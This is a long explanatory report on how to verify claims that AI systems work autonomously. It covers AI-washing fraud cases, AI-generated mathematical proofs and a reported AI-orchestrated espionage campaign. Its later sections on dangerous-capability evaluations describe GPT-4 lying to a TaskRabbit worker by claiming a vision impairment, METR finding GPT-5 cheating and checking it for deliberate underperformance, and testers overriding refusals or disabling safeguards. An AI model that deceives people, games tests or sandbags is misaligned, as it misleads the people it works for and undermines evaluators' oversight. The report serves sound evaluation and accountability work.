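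Joonko claimed to use AI to find job candidates, but the fraud was about its customers and revenue. The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reported founder Ilit Raz's plea in September 2026. When an investor grew suspicious in 2023 and asked for evidence, Raz sent a forged bank statement and purchase orders with forged signatures. An investor checking for hidden workers could be sent forged payroll records just as easily, so it is worth getting statements directly from the bank and calling a few suppliers.

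### The case against Nate's founder

Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) describe the two Saniger actions, filed on 9 April 2025, as the first AI-washing cases of the second Trump administration. The Presto order came out in the last week of the Biden administration, so this kind of enforcement continued after the change of government.

Saniger, a dual citizen of Spain and the United States, waived extradition and pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. MLex reported in December 2025 that his $250,000 bond let him live in Spain. By mid-2026 the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November, which made a trial before 2027 unlikely. The SEC's civil case was further behind because the agency had to serve him in Spain. The first conference in that case was due on 26 June 2026.

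Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of settling. That may be right for government cases, and a jury deciding what a founder knew would be new, but a private dispute had already produced a contested ruling. In spring 2026, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American business disputes, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about AI claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the ruling means that a company that presents its AI as a functioning product to attract investment can be liable if it isn't one.

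Whether one of Saniger's alleged statements was false could depend on how a phrase is defined. After a news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, he allegedly said that people handled only payment risks, data labelling, training and purchases in certain "edge cases". By then Nate's bots were completing a significant share of orders. "Edge cases" would be a fair description if people were completing 5% of purchases, but false if they were completing 60%. For a share between those, a jury would have to decide what the phrase meant to an investor. His earlier statements leave less room for argument, because the government says that almost every order was manual when he made them.

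### When human support is not fraud

Start-ups often begin with people doing work that software will do later, and defence lawyers can reasonably say that this isn't fraud if the investors know. Suppose a founder tells a fund that contractors enter 90% of orders and that the company hopes to reduce this to 20% within two years. If the share is still 90% two years later, the fund has made a bad investment, but the founder didn't lie if they believed the forecast. If the founder had said that the software already handled 80% of orders, the statement would have been false when it was made.

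This defence depends on which investors knew. Telling the first fund about the contractors doesn't excuse a false statement to the second, and a general remark that "humans are in the loop" may not be enough if the humans are doing nearly everything. The argument that an investor should have guessed, since everyone knows early AI products need help, is weak when the investor asked directly and received a reassuring percentage, as one of Nate's investors allegedly did.

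### Customers and unsupported claims

In consumer law, the FTC's long-standing policy is that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company had no good evidence, even if nobody knows the true figure. It could win on that ground alone against a company that advertises "99% automated" but has never counted its operators' interventions. Securities law mostly lacks this option.

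The best-known example is DoNotPay, which advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the FTC finalised the order in early 2025. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. A test on general text had found it to be 53% accurate.

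These products did less than their sellers promised, but they didn't rely on hidden workers. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that could supposedly replace human sales staff on the phone. That case was closer to one about hidden workers, but the complaint was mainly about promised earnings and refunds, and it didn't accuse the company of secretly using people to make the calls. The main 2025 cases over concealed workers, Presto and Nate, both concern what the companies told investors.

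The same law could cover a hidden operator. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to customers, so if a company says "our AI takes your notes" and a person takes them, the agency wouldn't have to prove that the notes were bad. It might also have a privacy case, because the customer agreed to let software, not a stranger, listen to the meeting.

### Who may say "self-driving"

Some governments now restrict the words companies can use to market cars, without requiring proof that a claim is false. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market any other vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve, such as "self-driving" and "driverless". Once a term is reserved, a prosecutor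 would need to show only that a company used it for an unauthorised vehicle, which is much easier than proving how well the vehicle drives.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A vehicle with a hidden remote driver would clearly fail this test, and so would one with a supervisor watching live video, ready to brake. A vehicle with a remote assistant who occasionally answers the car's requests for advice probably wouldn't. A ride could therefore count as autonomous under the Act even if a person's advice changed what the car did, as it did in the case of the Waymo car and the school bus.

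California's case against Tesla concerned visible human help, from the driver in the front seat. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's website said the features needed an attentive driver, but the department argued that a disclaimer doesn't cure a misleading name by contradicting it. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. It has since sued to overturn the finding.

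China acted faster. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for assisted-driving systems. Rules like these are simple to enforce, but a company that may legally call its cars self-driving can still keep secret how often people intervene.

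### What enforcement gives a verifier

Regulators' greatest advantage is access to internal messages. A timing test or a visit to Presto could not have uncovered its executives' private complaints about the company's claims. Investors can therefore learn from published orders and legal complaints, even about companies they have no stake in, because these documents describe how the concealment worked and which records revealed it.

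But this evidence usually comes too late for the people who lost money. The SEC and prosecutors charged Saniger nearly four years after Nate's second funding round and about two years after the company collapsed. The last misleading statement in the SEC's case against Presto dates from May 2023, but the SEC didn't issue its order until January 2025, when Presto's shares no longer traded on Nasdaq. Investors are suing more often (Quinn Emanuel cites a count of seven AI-related class actions in 2023 and sixteen in 2025), but they too usually sue after the share price has fallen.

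Most of the government's cases against companies also end in settlements without an admission. The findings in the Presto order came out of the company's settlement offer and don't bind anyone else. They are still good evidence, since they quote documents and Presto agreed to their publication, but no court has tested them. The absence of an enforcement action is much weaker evidence that a company is honest, because regulators investigate only a few companies and may never notice a small start-up with hidden operators.

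Companies are mostly not liable for vague praise of their products, because American courts treat phrases like "revolutionary AI" as puffery, meaning sales talk too general for a reasonable person to rely on. The Delaware ruling narrows this exception for companies that claim to have a working product, but a company that says only that its service is "powered by AI" may avoid liability if it uses any AI.

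An investor or large customer can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the claim in the contract. If a company warrants that people intervened in fewer than 5% of last quarter's orders, and the contract defines an intervention, the buyer can usually recover its loss by showing that the figure was wrong, without proving that anyone lied. A founder who has been quoting the figure may refuse to warrant it only because the company's lawyer is cautious, so the buyer should ask what figure the company would warrant.

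## Judging one-off claims: proofs and cyberattacks credited to AI alone

A buyer can check a warranty about last quarter's orders by counting how often people intervened across thousands of them. A theorem's first proof or a particular break-in at a company can't be repeated, so it has no intervention rate. A verifier has to find out what people did during the event and beforehand, which usually only the people making the claim know.

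### A correct proof doesn't show who found it

Computers can now check many of the proofs that AI systems produce. In a language such as Lean, the theorem and its proof are code, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. If the check succeeds, the theorem is proved, but the check can't show whether an AI produced the proof alone. Lean would give the same result if a person had put the central idea in a prompt or typed the whole proof.

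The check also covers only the theorem as stated in the code, which may not be the one people had in mind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe a similar problem with proofs in ordinary language. They gave Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, 700 Paul Erdős problems that a database listed as open. It produced 63 technically correct answers, but 50 relied on a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.

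A short formal statement reduces this risk. In October 2026 OpenAI published a major result about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

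An AI system can also work alone without discovering anything. In five of its 13 answers to the question Erdős meant, Aletheia identified solutions already in the literature, and another four answers matched solutions that the human checkers later found there. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, then deleted the post. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet. Mathematicians had already done the work, so the model needed no human help during the task.

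### What the 2026 announcements disclosed

OpenAI released its zeta result in a batch of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention".

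Two other announcements concerned old theorems. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes one for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

| Announcement | Human acts disclosed | What the wording leaves open |
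|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Choosing about 4,000 problems, prompting the model, releasing results on 372 and withdrawing three papers | What people did when a single prompt wasn't enough |
| Minimum spanning trees | Checking, simplifying and clarifying the argument | How many prompts "minimal" covers, and whether any contained a hint |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days | How often the researcher changed the agents' course |
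| Finite simple groups | Staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days | Who decided how to repair the errors that the work exposed in published arguments |

OpenAI's most famous result, the zeta proof, doesn't fit the description "mostly a single prompt." Leech and colleagues note that, according to the company, it didn't come from the standard procedure. They also found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with a compressed summary of the model's attempts at each. About 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, which help show that a proof is correct but not whether the AI produced it without human help.

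Even a single prompt can contain a great deal of help, such as a strategy that took an expert months to find. When OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in enough effort. Prompts like this are preparation, part of the scaffold of software, prompts and tools that people build around a model. They are much less worrying than a prompt that contains the key idea, but readers can tell which kind was used only if the prompt is public.

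Khanna, Putterman and Song gave away credit they could have kept, which normally makes a statement more believable. But Feng, Trinh and colleagues warn that mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate AI's part in their work, because doing so brings publicity. The three researchers' simplifications came after the main ideas existed, so they don't affect who found those ideas. Their checking might have contributed to the ideas if they rejected earlier attempts and told the model what was wrong.

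The two computer-checked proofs of old theorems involve a different kind of claim. Their main ideas were known to come from published human work, so the achievement is mostly the labour. That makes the hours people spent a better measure of autonomy than authorship. Even at 12 hours a day, Anthropic's researcher would have spent only 132 hours directing the agents.

### Schemes for disclosing human help

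Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose rating each result for both autonomy and mathematical significance. The autonomy levels are H (primarily human), C (collaboration) and A (essentially autonomous). Significance runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. They rate one of Aletheia's Erdős solutions A1, meaning it was essentially autonomous but low in significance.

Level A is less strict than the definition of autonomy used here because it excludes only "essential" human intervention. The Erdős solutions qualify even though people corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. People also wrote the final text of the research papers, on the principle that only humans can be accountable for a paper.

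They also suggest publishing a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that shows who did what, in order, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, lists three questions from a person and three fully correct answers from Aletheia. The card for another paper records that Aletheia outlined a proof and people worked out the details.

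Cards are easy to read, but the researchers being judged write them and decide what to include. Feng, Trinh and colleagues admit elsewhere that the interaction behind one of the papers with a card was "too messy to replicate exactly". The raw record is therefore more useful in a dispute.

The First Proof challenge set a rule on human help in advance. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions that they had solved but never posted online, and they released their encrypted answers about a week later. They wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop", and asked participants to share complete transcripts. On their website, they added that the AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem.

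Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, identified two gaps in this rule. It was unclear whether a person could ask the AI to clarify a step, and knowing what to ask takes expertise even if the question contains no mathematics. The rule also seemed to let experts choose the best of several attempts. The team pasted in the problems unchanged and didn't interact with the agents afterwards, but they ran two versions of Aletheia and used their own expertise to pick a preferred answer to each problem. By majority expert opinion, one version solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five, while the preferred answers solved six, so selection added one or two.

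OpenAI was more involved in its own attempt. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for clarifications after experts gave feedback, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. Suggesting a strategy probably broke the First Proof rule if the strategy was mathematical. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that the process wasn't a properly controlled evaluation. It also published examples meant to simulate how its staff interacted with the model, but these are much weaker evidence than the original messages would be.

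For the second batch of problems, the organisers stopped relying on participants' accounts and ran all four AI systems on cloud machines they controlled (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction. The organisers restricted incoming connections and required logs that they could publish. They describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. It was not fully guaranteed because the systems still had to contact outside models over the internet.

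Together, the four systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. But even when people are excluded from a test, systems can still use their earlier ideas. Three of the systems solved one problem by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar problem, and several solutions even reused his terms and labels without citing him.

### What would settle a dispute over a proof

Such a dispute arose from the announcement in September 2026 that OpenAI's model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits 10,000 "autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could be both autonomous and under direction if each worked alone between instructions, but then the project as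 a whole was a collaboration.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and whether their private material in its coding tool had played a role. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution used a method similar to theirs, but its solution to a related problem was totally different. Similar methods are weak evidence of copying, because both groups could have built on the same published research.

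A full transcript would show what OpenAI's staff told the agents. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports 2.7 million messages. Reading them at one minute each would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 working years. A verifier could instead extract every human-written message, if the log is complete and correctly labeled.

But a transcript wouldn't show why OpenAI chose this problem or what its model had already learned. Axios reports that the company started after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. Even without mathematical details, such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a problem is within reach. OpenAI said it had not accessed the two mathematicians' user data, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. To investigate that, an outsider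 would need dated records of the training data, or a successful rerun with a model trained before the two mathematicians began their work.

The number of failed attempts shows how selective an announcement is. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten successes, and Willison (2026) noted the lack of information about how many other problems the company had tried. In October the company did give a total, reporting results on 372 of 4,000 problems. That is a rate of about 9%, or about 6% counting only those that OpenAI regards as fully solved. Aletheia's rate on the Erdős problems was much lower, with four new full or partial solutions from 700 attempts.

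Many failed attempts don't necessarily mean that people helped, because the selection can be automatic, as when the proof checker Lean rejects 99 wrong proofs and accepts the hundredth. But an expert who reads 100 drafts and picks out the promising one has intervened.

A rerun by outsiders is the best evidence that the published prompt was enough, but Feng, Trinh and colleagues call research problems "effectively single use". Once a solution is online, a model may find it. The outsiders would therefore need the original model, frozen and without internet access, and might have to run it many times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 20 of 20 reruns. OpenAI hasn't released the model behind the October manuscripts, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers criticised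 this. OpenAI could still let outsiders test the model on new, unpublished problems. That would show whether the model can do such work alone, though not who found the earlier proofs.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

A cyberattack is harder to judge than a proof, because the attackers don't explain what they did and victims often stay silent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

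Anthropic said people decided whether to move from scouting a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and what data to take. People who make these decisions control the outcome, so the campaign wasn't autonomous. Anthropic also said Claude sometimes invented or exaggerated findings, so somebody had to check its results.

Security researchers soon asked for evidence. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported complaints that the company had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own networks). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts that attackers were getting so much more from AI than other users were.

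Indicators of compromise would help to confirm that the attacks happened, but they wouldn't show how much of the work AI did. To judge that, an independent investigator would need Anthropic's records of what the attackers typed and what Claude did in response. Publishing these records could expose victims or teach other attackers, but Anthropic could show them to a trusted outsider.

A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A person typing each request couldn't match even the lower speed, but the error was large, and outsiders didn't have the records they would have needed to catch it.

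### What "80% to 90% of the work" measures

A percentage of work means little until someone says what the unit is. Suppose people build an AI system for break-ins and use it once:

| Unit of work | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Hours during the operation | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Hours including preparation | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Decisions to proceed | 0 | 5 | 0% |

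All four percentages describe the same event. The first helps a defender judge how fast an attack can move, and the third helps someone judge how many skilled people this one took.

Anthropic's estimate appears to cover the hands-on work of the intrusions. The company could see what passed through Claude, but not the hours people spent elsewhere choosing targets, building their system or reading stolen files. The number of human decisions is also unclear. People made about six critical decisions if the whole operation was one campaign, but they may have made up to 180 if each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign.

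The estimate is still informative because Anthropic had direct access to the conversations. The report was also awkward for a company that is supposed to prevent such misuse, although it advertised Claude's abilities. It is reasonable to believe that AI carried out most of the individual steps and to treat the exact percentage as a rough judgement.

Other hacking claims have needed similar qualifications. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks files for payment. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so there had been no attack. The same year, the start-up XBOW used what it called a fully autonomous system to reach the top of a US ranking of people who report security flaws. XBOW disclosed that its staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them, as the ranking's operator required.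 The system may well have found every flaw alone, but the reviewers contributed to its record of accurate reports.

### Questions to ask about any such announcement

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about AI's mathematical abilities, with blanks for the expense, the level of human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the results. Most of these blanks suit a cyberattack as well. For a one-off event, a verifier should ask:

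1. Who chose the problem or target, and what did they already know about it?
2. What did people write to the system, from the first prompt to the last correction?
3. How many attempts failed, and did a person or a program pick the success?
4. Who checked, edited or approved the result, and could they have changed it?
5. If the announcement gives a percentage, what is the unit, and does it include preparation?
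6. Which outsider has seen the complete record?
7. Can anyone outside the company run the same system again, or test it on something new?

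## Human help in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected network. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. Unlike a one-off proof or a real break-in, the test can run many times, and the tester can decide beforehand what people may do during it. Human help still affects the results, often without anyone meaning to mislead.

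### Two kinds of threshold

Some thresholds concern what a model can do without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes one criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's top risk rating for cybersecurity. Given only a high-level goal, the model must devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. A successful attack doesn't meet this criterion if a tester told the model which server to look at.

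Other thresholds concern how much a model helps a person. For example, OpenAI treats a model as high-risk in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers can measure this help with an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts the same task with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

An uplift trial studies human work, so human participation is expected, but undisclosed help can still distort the results. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. If four of the 12 would have failed without a supervisor quietly correcting their mistakes, the model's real advantage is two additional successes instead of six.

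A result for an autonomy threshold can mislead about a misuse threshold, and vice versa. A model that needs a hint every hour can't act alone, but it may be very useful to a skilled criminal who can supply the hints. In a 2025 espionage campaign, people made the main decisions while AI did most of the hands-on work.

### Help that makes a model look more dangerous

A small hint can make a large difference. A tester who has watched a model repeat the same mistake for an hour may suggest trying another folder to save time, but finding the right folder may have been the hardest part of the task.

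Repairs to the test environment can also help the model. If a server in the test network crashes, the tester has to restart it. But if the tester also notices that the model has been using the wrong password format and changes the server to accept it, the tester has solved part of the task for the model.

Reporting only the best of several attempts also raises a score. A model that solves a task on 25% of attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in ten. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, says the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another set at least once. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when an attacker can retry easily and see immediately whether an attempt worked, but not when an expert has to pick out the successful attempt.

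A developer may welcome an inflated score as advertising, and an evaluator may get more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. But a false alarm might lead a company to withhold a useful model, or a government to spend its limited testing budget on the wrong risk.

### Safeguards and weak tests that make a model look safer

A system can seem safe because people or external filters block requests that the model would answer. Suppose a tester sends a chat service 100 requests for help with hacking. The model refuses 60, and a filter or a human moderator blocks 35 of the other 40. The tester sees 95 refusals, which is a fair measure of the service that day. But someone who stole the model and ran it without these safeguards would get answers to 40 of the requests. If the blocking depends on human moderators, the service itself may also become less safe when they are busy.

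The same model may also refuse different things for different users. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and trained the model itself to adjust its refusals for these users. This safeguard is sensible, but it means a tester's results can depend on how OpenAI has classified their account.

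A tester who prepares too little can also make a model look safer than it is. A model may fail because it ran out of time, had poor tools or misunderstood badly written instructions. Attackers can spend months fixing these problems, while an outside evaluator may have only days before a release. A developer that wants to release a model quickly, or to avoid expensive safeguards, has little reason to point out that the test was too weak.

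A model might deliberately underperform. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked GPT-5 for this before its release. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which could have made the model look more capable than it was.

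### Scaffolding or help on the task?

Good preparation usually includes building a scaffold around the model, and its prompts and tools can greatly change the score. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the result from ARC Prize, the test's organiser. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

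Neither score is wrong, and the gap isn't evidence that anyone helped with the answers. The standard setup is better for comparing models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on it than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 79%. The adapted setup gives a better idea of what Astra can do when someone has fitted the tools to it. For a dangerous capability, that usually matters more, since a serious attacker would fit the tools too.

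A scaffold is legitimate if its builders finish it before seeing the test tasks, use it unchanged on all of them, and include nothing about particular answers. It can include a program that saves the model's notes when its memory fills up, but a line in the prompt revealing that the administrator's password is in the backup folder counts as human help.

"Always check backup folders for passwords" is harder to classify. It is ordinary advice that any hacker might give, but it works as a hint if the author wrote it after studying the test network. Evaluators can check by trying the scaffold on a network its author has never seen. If most of the improvement disappears, the scaffold probably contained help with the original task.

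The labour needed to build a scaffold also affects how worrying a result is. If ten specialists needed six months to build it, few criminals could build their own, but more could use it if someone published it.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story from a dangerous-capability evaluation leaves out most of the human help. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. The card included an exchange with a worker hired through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. As Boing Boing (2023) retold it, GPT-4 messaged the worker asking for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then provided the solution.

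The evaluators belonged to ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. In ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they published a much fuller record, which shows who did what:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs | The prompt |
| Supplying a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
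| Writing the job description, offering $20 and choosing a worker | GPT-4 |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, on GPT-4's commands |
| Opening the 2Captcha account | The worker |
| Thinking of asking the worker to solve the CAPTCHA that blocked the login | A researcher |
| Inventing the vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| Solving two CAPTCHAs | The worker |

The researcher gave the hint after GPT-4 had the new account but met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. GPT-4 planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with the reasoning that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 then went back to the worker. The researcher who operated the browser was also "fairly forgiving" when GPT-4's commands were ambiguous.

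The attempt also failed, because the second CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 had tipped the worker and returned to the login page. The researcher then ended the run.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a commentary on the episode, says that most people know only sensational accounts of a lying AI that manipulated a worker. The popular version is misleading, but GPT-4 did come up with the lie. Nothing in the published record shows anyone telling the model to deceive the worker. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could lie to a person to get something done, but it does little to show that the model could have arranged the job by itself.

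The evaluators let people help the model past obstacles that seemed trivial because they wanted to see capabilities just beyond the reach of current models. This was defensible because such a test can give early warning of what the next model may do unaided. The mistake was to publish the exchange without mentioning the help, because readers took it as a description of what GPT-4 could already do.

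The same group used stricter rules in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which covers 48 runs. Nobody helped an agent that was stuck. Human overseers could fix faulty tools, and they could override refusals by replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. In a run about targeted phishing, they overrode refusals ten times, in about 6% of the agent's actions. The only other intervention in the 48 runs was ending a browsing session that had reached a CAPTCHA.

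Overriding a model's refusal is an intervention, since it changes what happens next. But in a capability test, it is much less of a problem than giving a hint, because it removes a safeguard without telling the model how to do the task. An attacker may also be able to remove that safeguard.

### The UK institute's network test

By December 2026 evaluators could run much harder tests without a person at the keyboard. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in "without human help" in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, with an unrelated fault cutting short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

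The AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra so that refusals couldn't make the models look less capable. Its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results don't show how the models behave with safeguards on, as in public use.

A setup error gave the models some accidental help. According to Thesis9, they started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though without login details. They were in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. This weakens the evidence that they could have broken in from outside, but not the evidence about what they could do once inside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which is better than guessing how much the error mattered.

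The network also had automated defences but no security staff watching it. This doesn't affect whether the models acted alone, but a real company's staff might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

The result could also understate what the models can do. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. The model's failure under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that nobody could make it succeed.

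Press summaries added another selection effect. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that was the fastest of its 12 runs. That run cost about $50 in computing, compared with a median of about $168.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Human testers attempt a large set of tasks, and the time they need measures each task's difficulty (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR put the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

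The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work for 27 hours without supervision. The model may finish much sooner or take longer.

A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so nobody has to talk to the model during a run. People design and time the tasks beforehand and look for cheating afterwards. The newer open-ended tasks need more human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. Scoring finished work isn't an intervention unless the scorer sends comments back and lets the model try again.

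Even occasional hints could double a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the tasks get twice as long. With hints, it solves half of the four-hour tasks, so its horizon appears to be four hours. Without them, it would solve only a third of those tasks, which is odds of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 1, so its real horizon is two hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the hints would make the model look about 3.6 months more advanced.

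### METR's review of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied a similar question for a whole company: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Some of Anthropic's safety rules depend on the answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

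METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Human and AI contributions are harder to separate using logs when people and AI work on the same project every day than in a test with 20 tasks.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building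 AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

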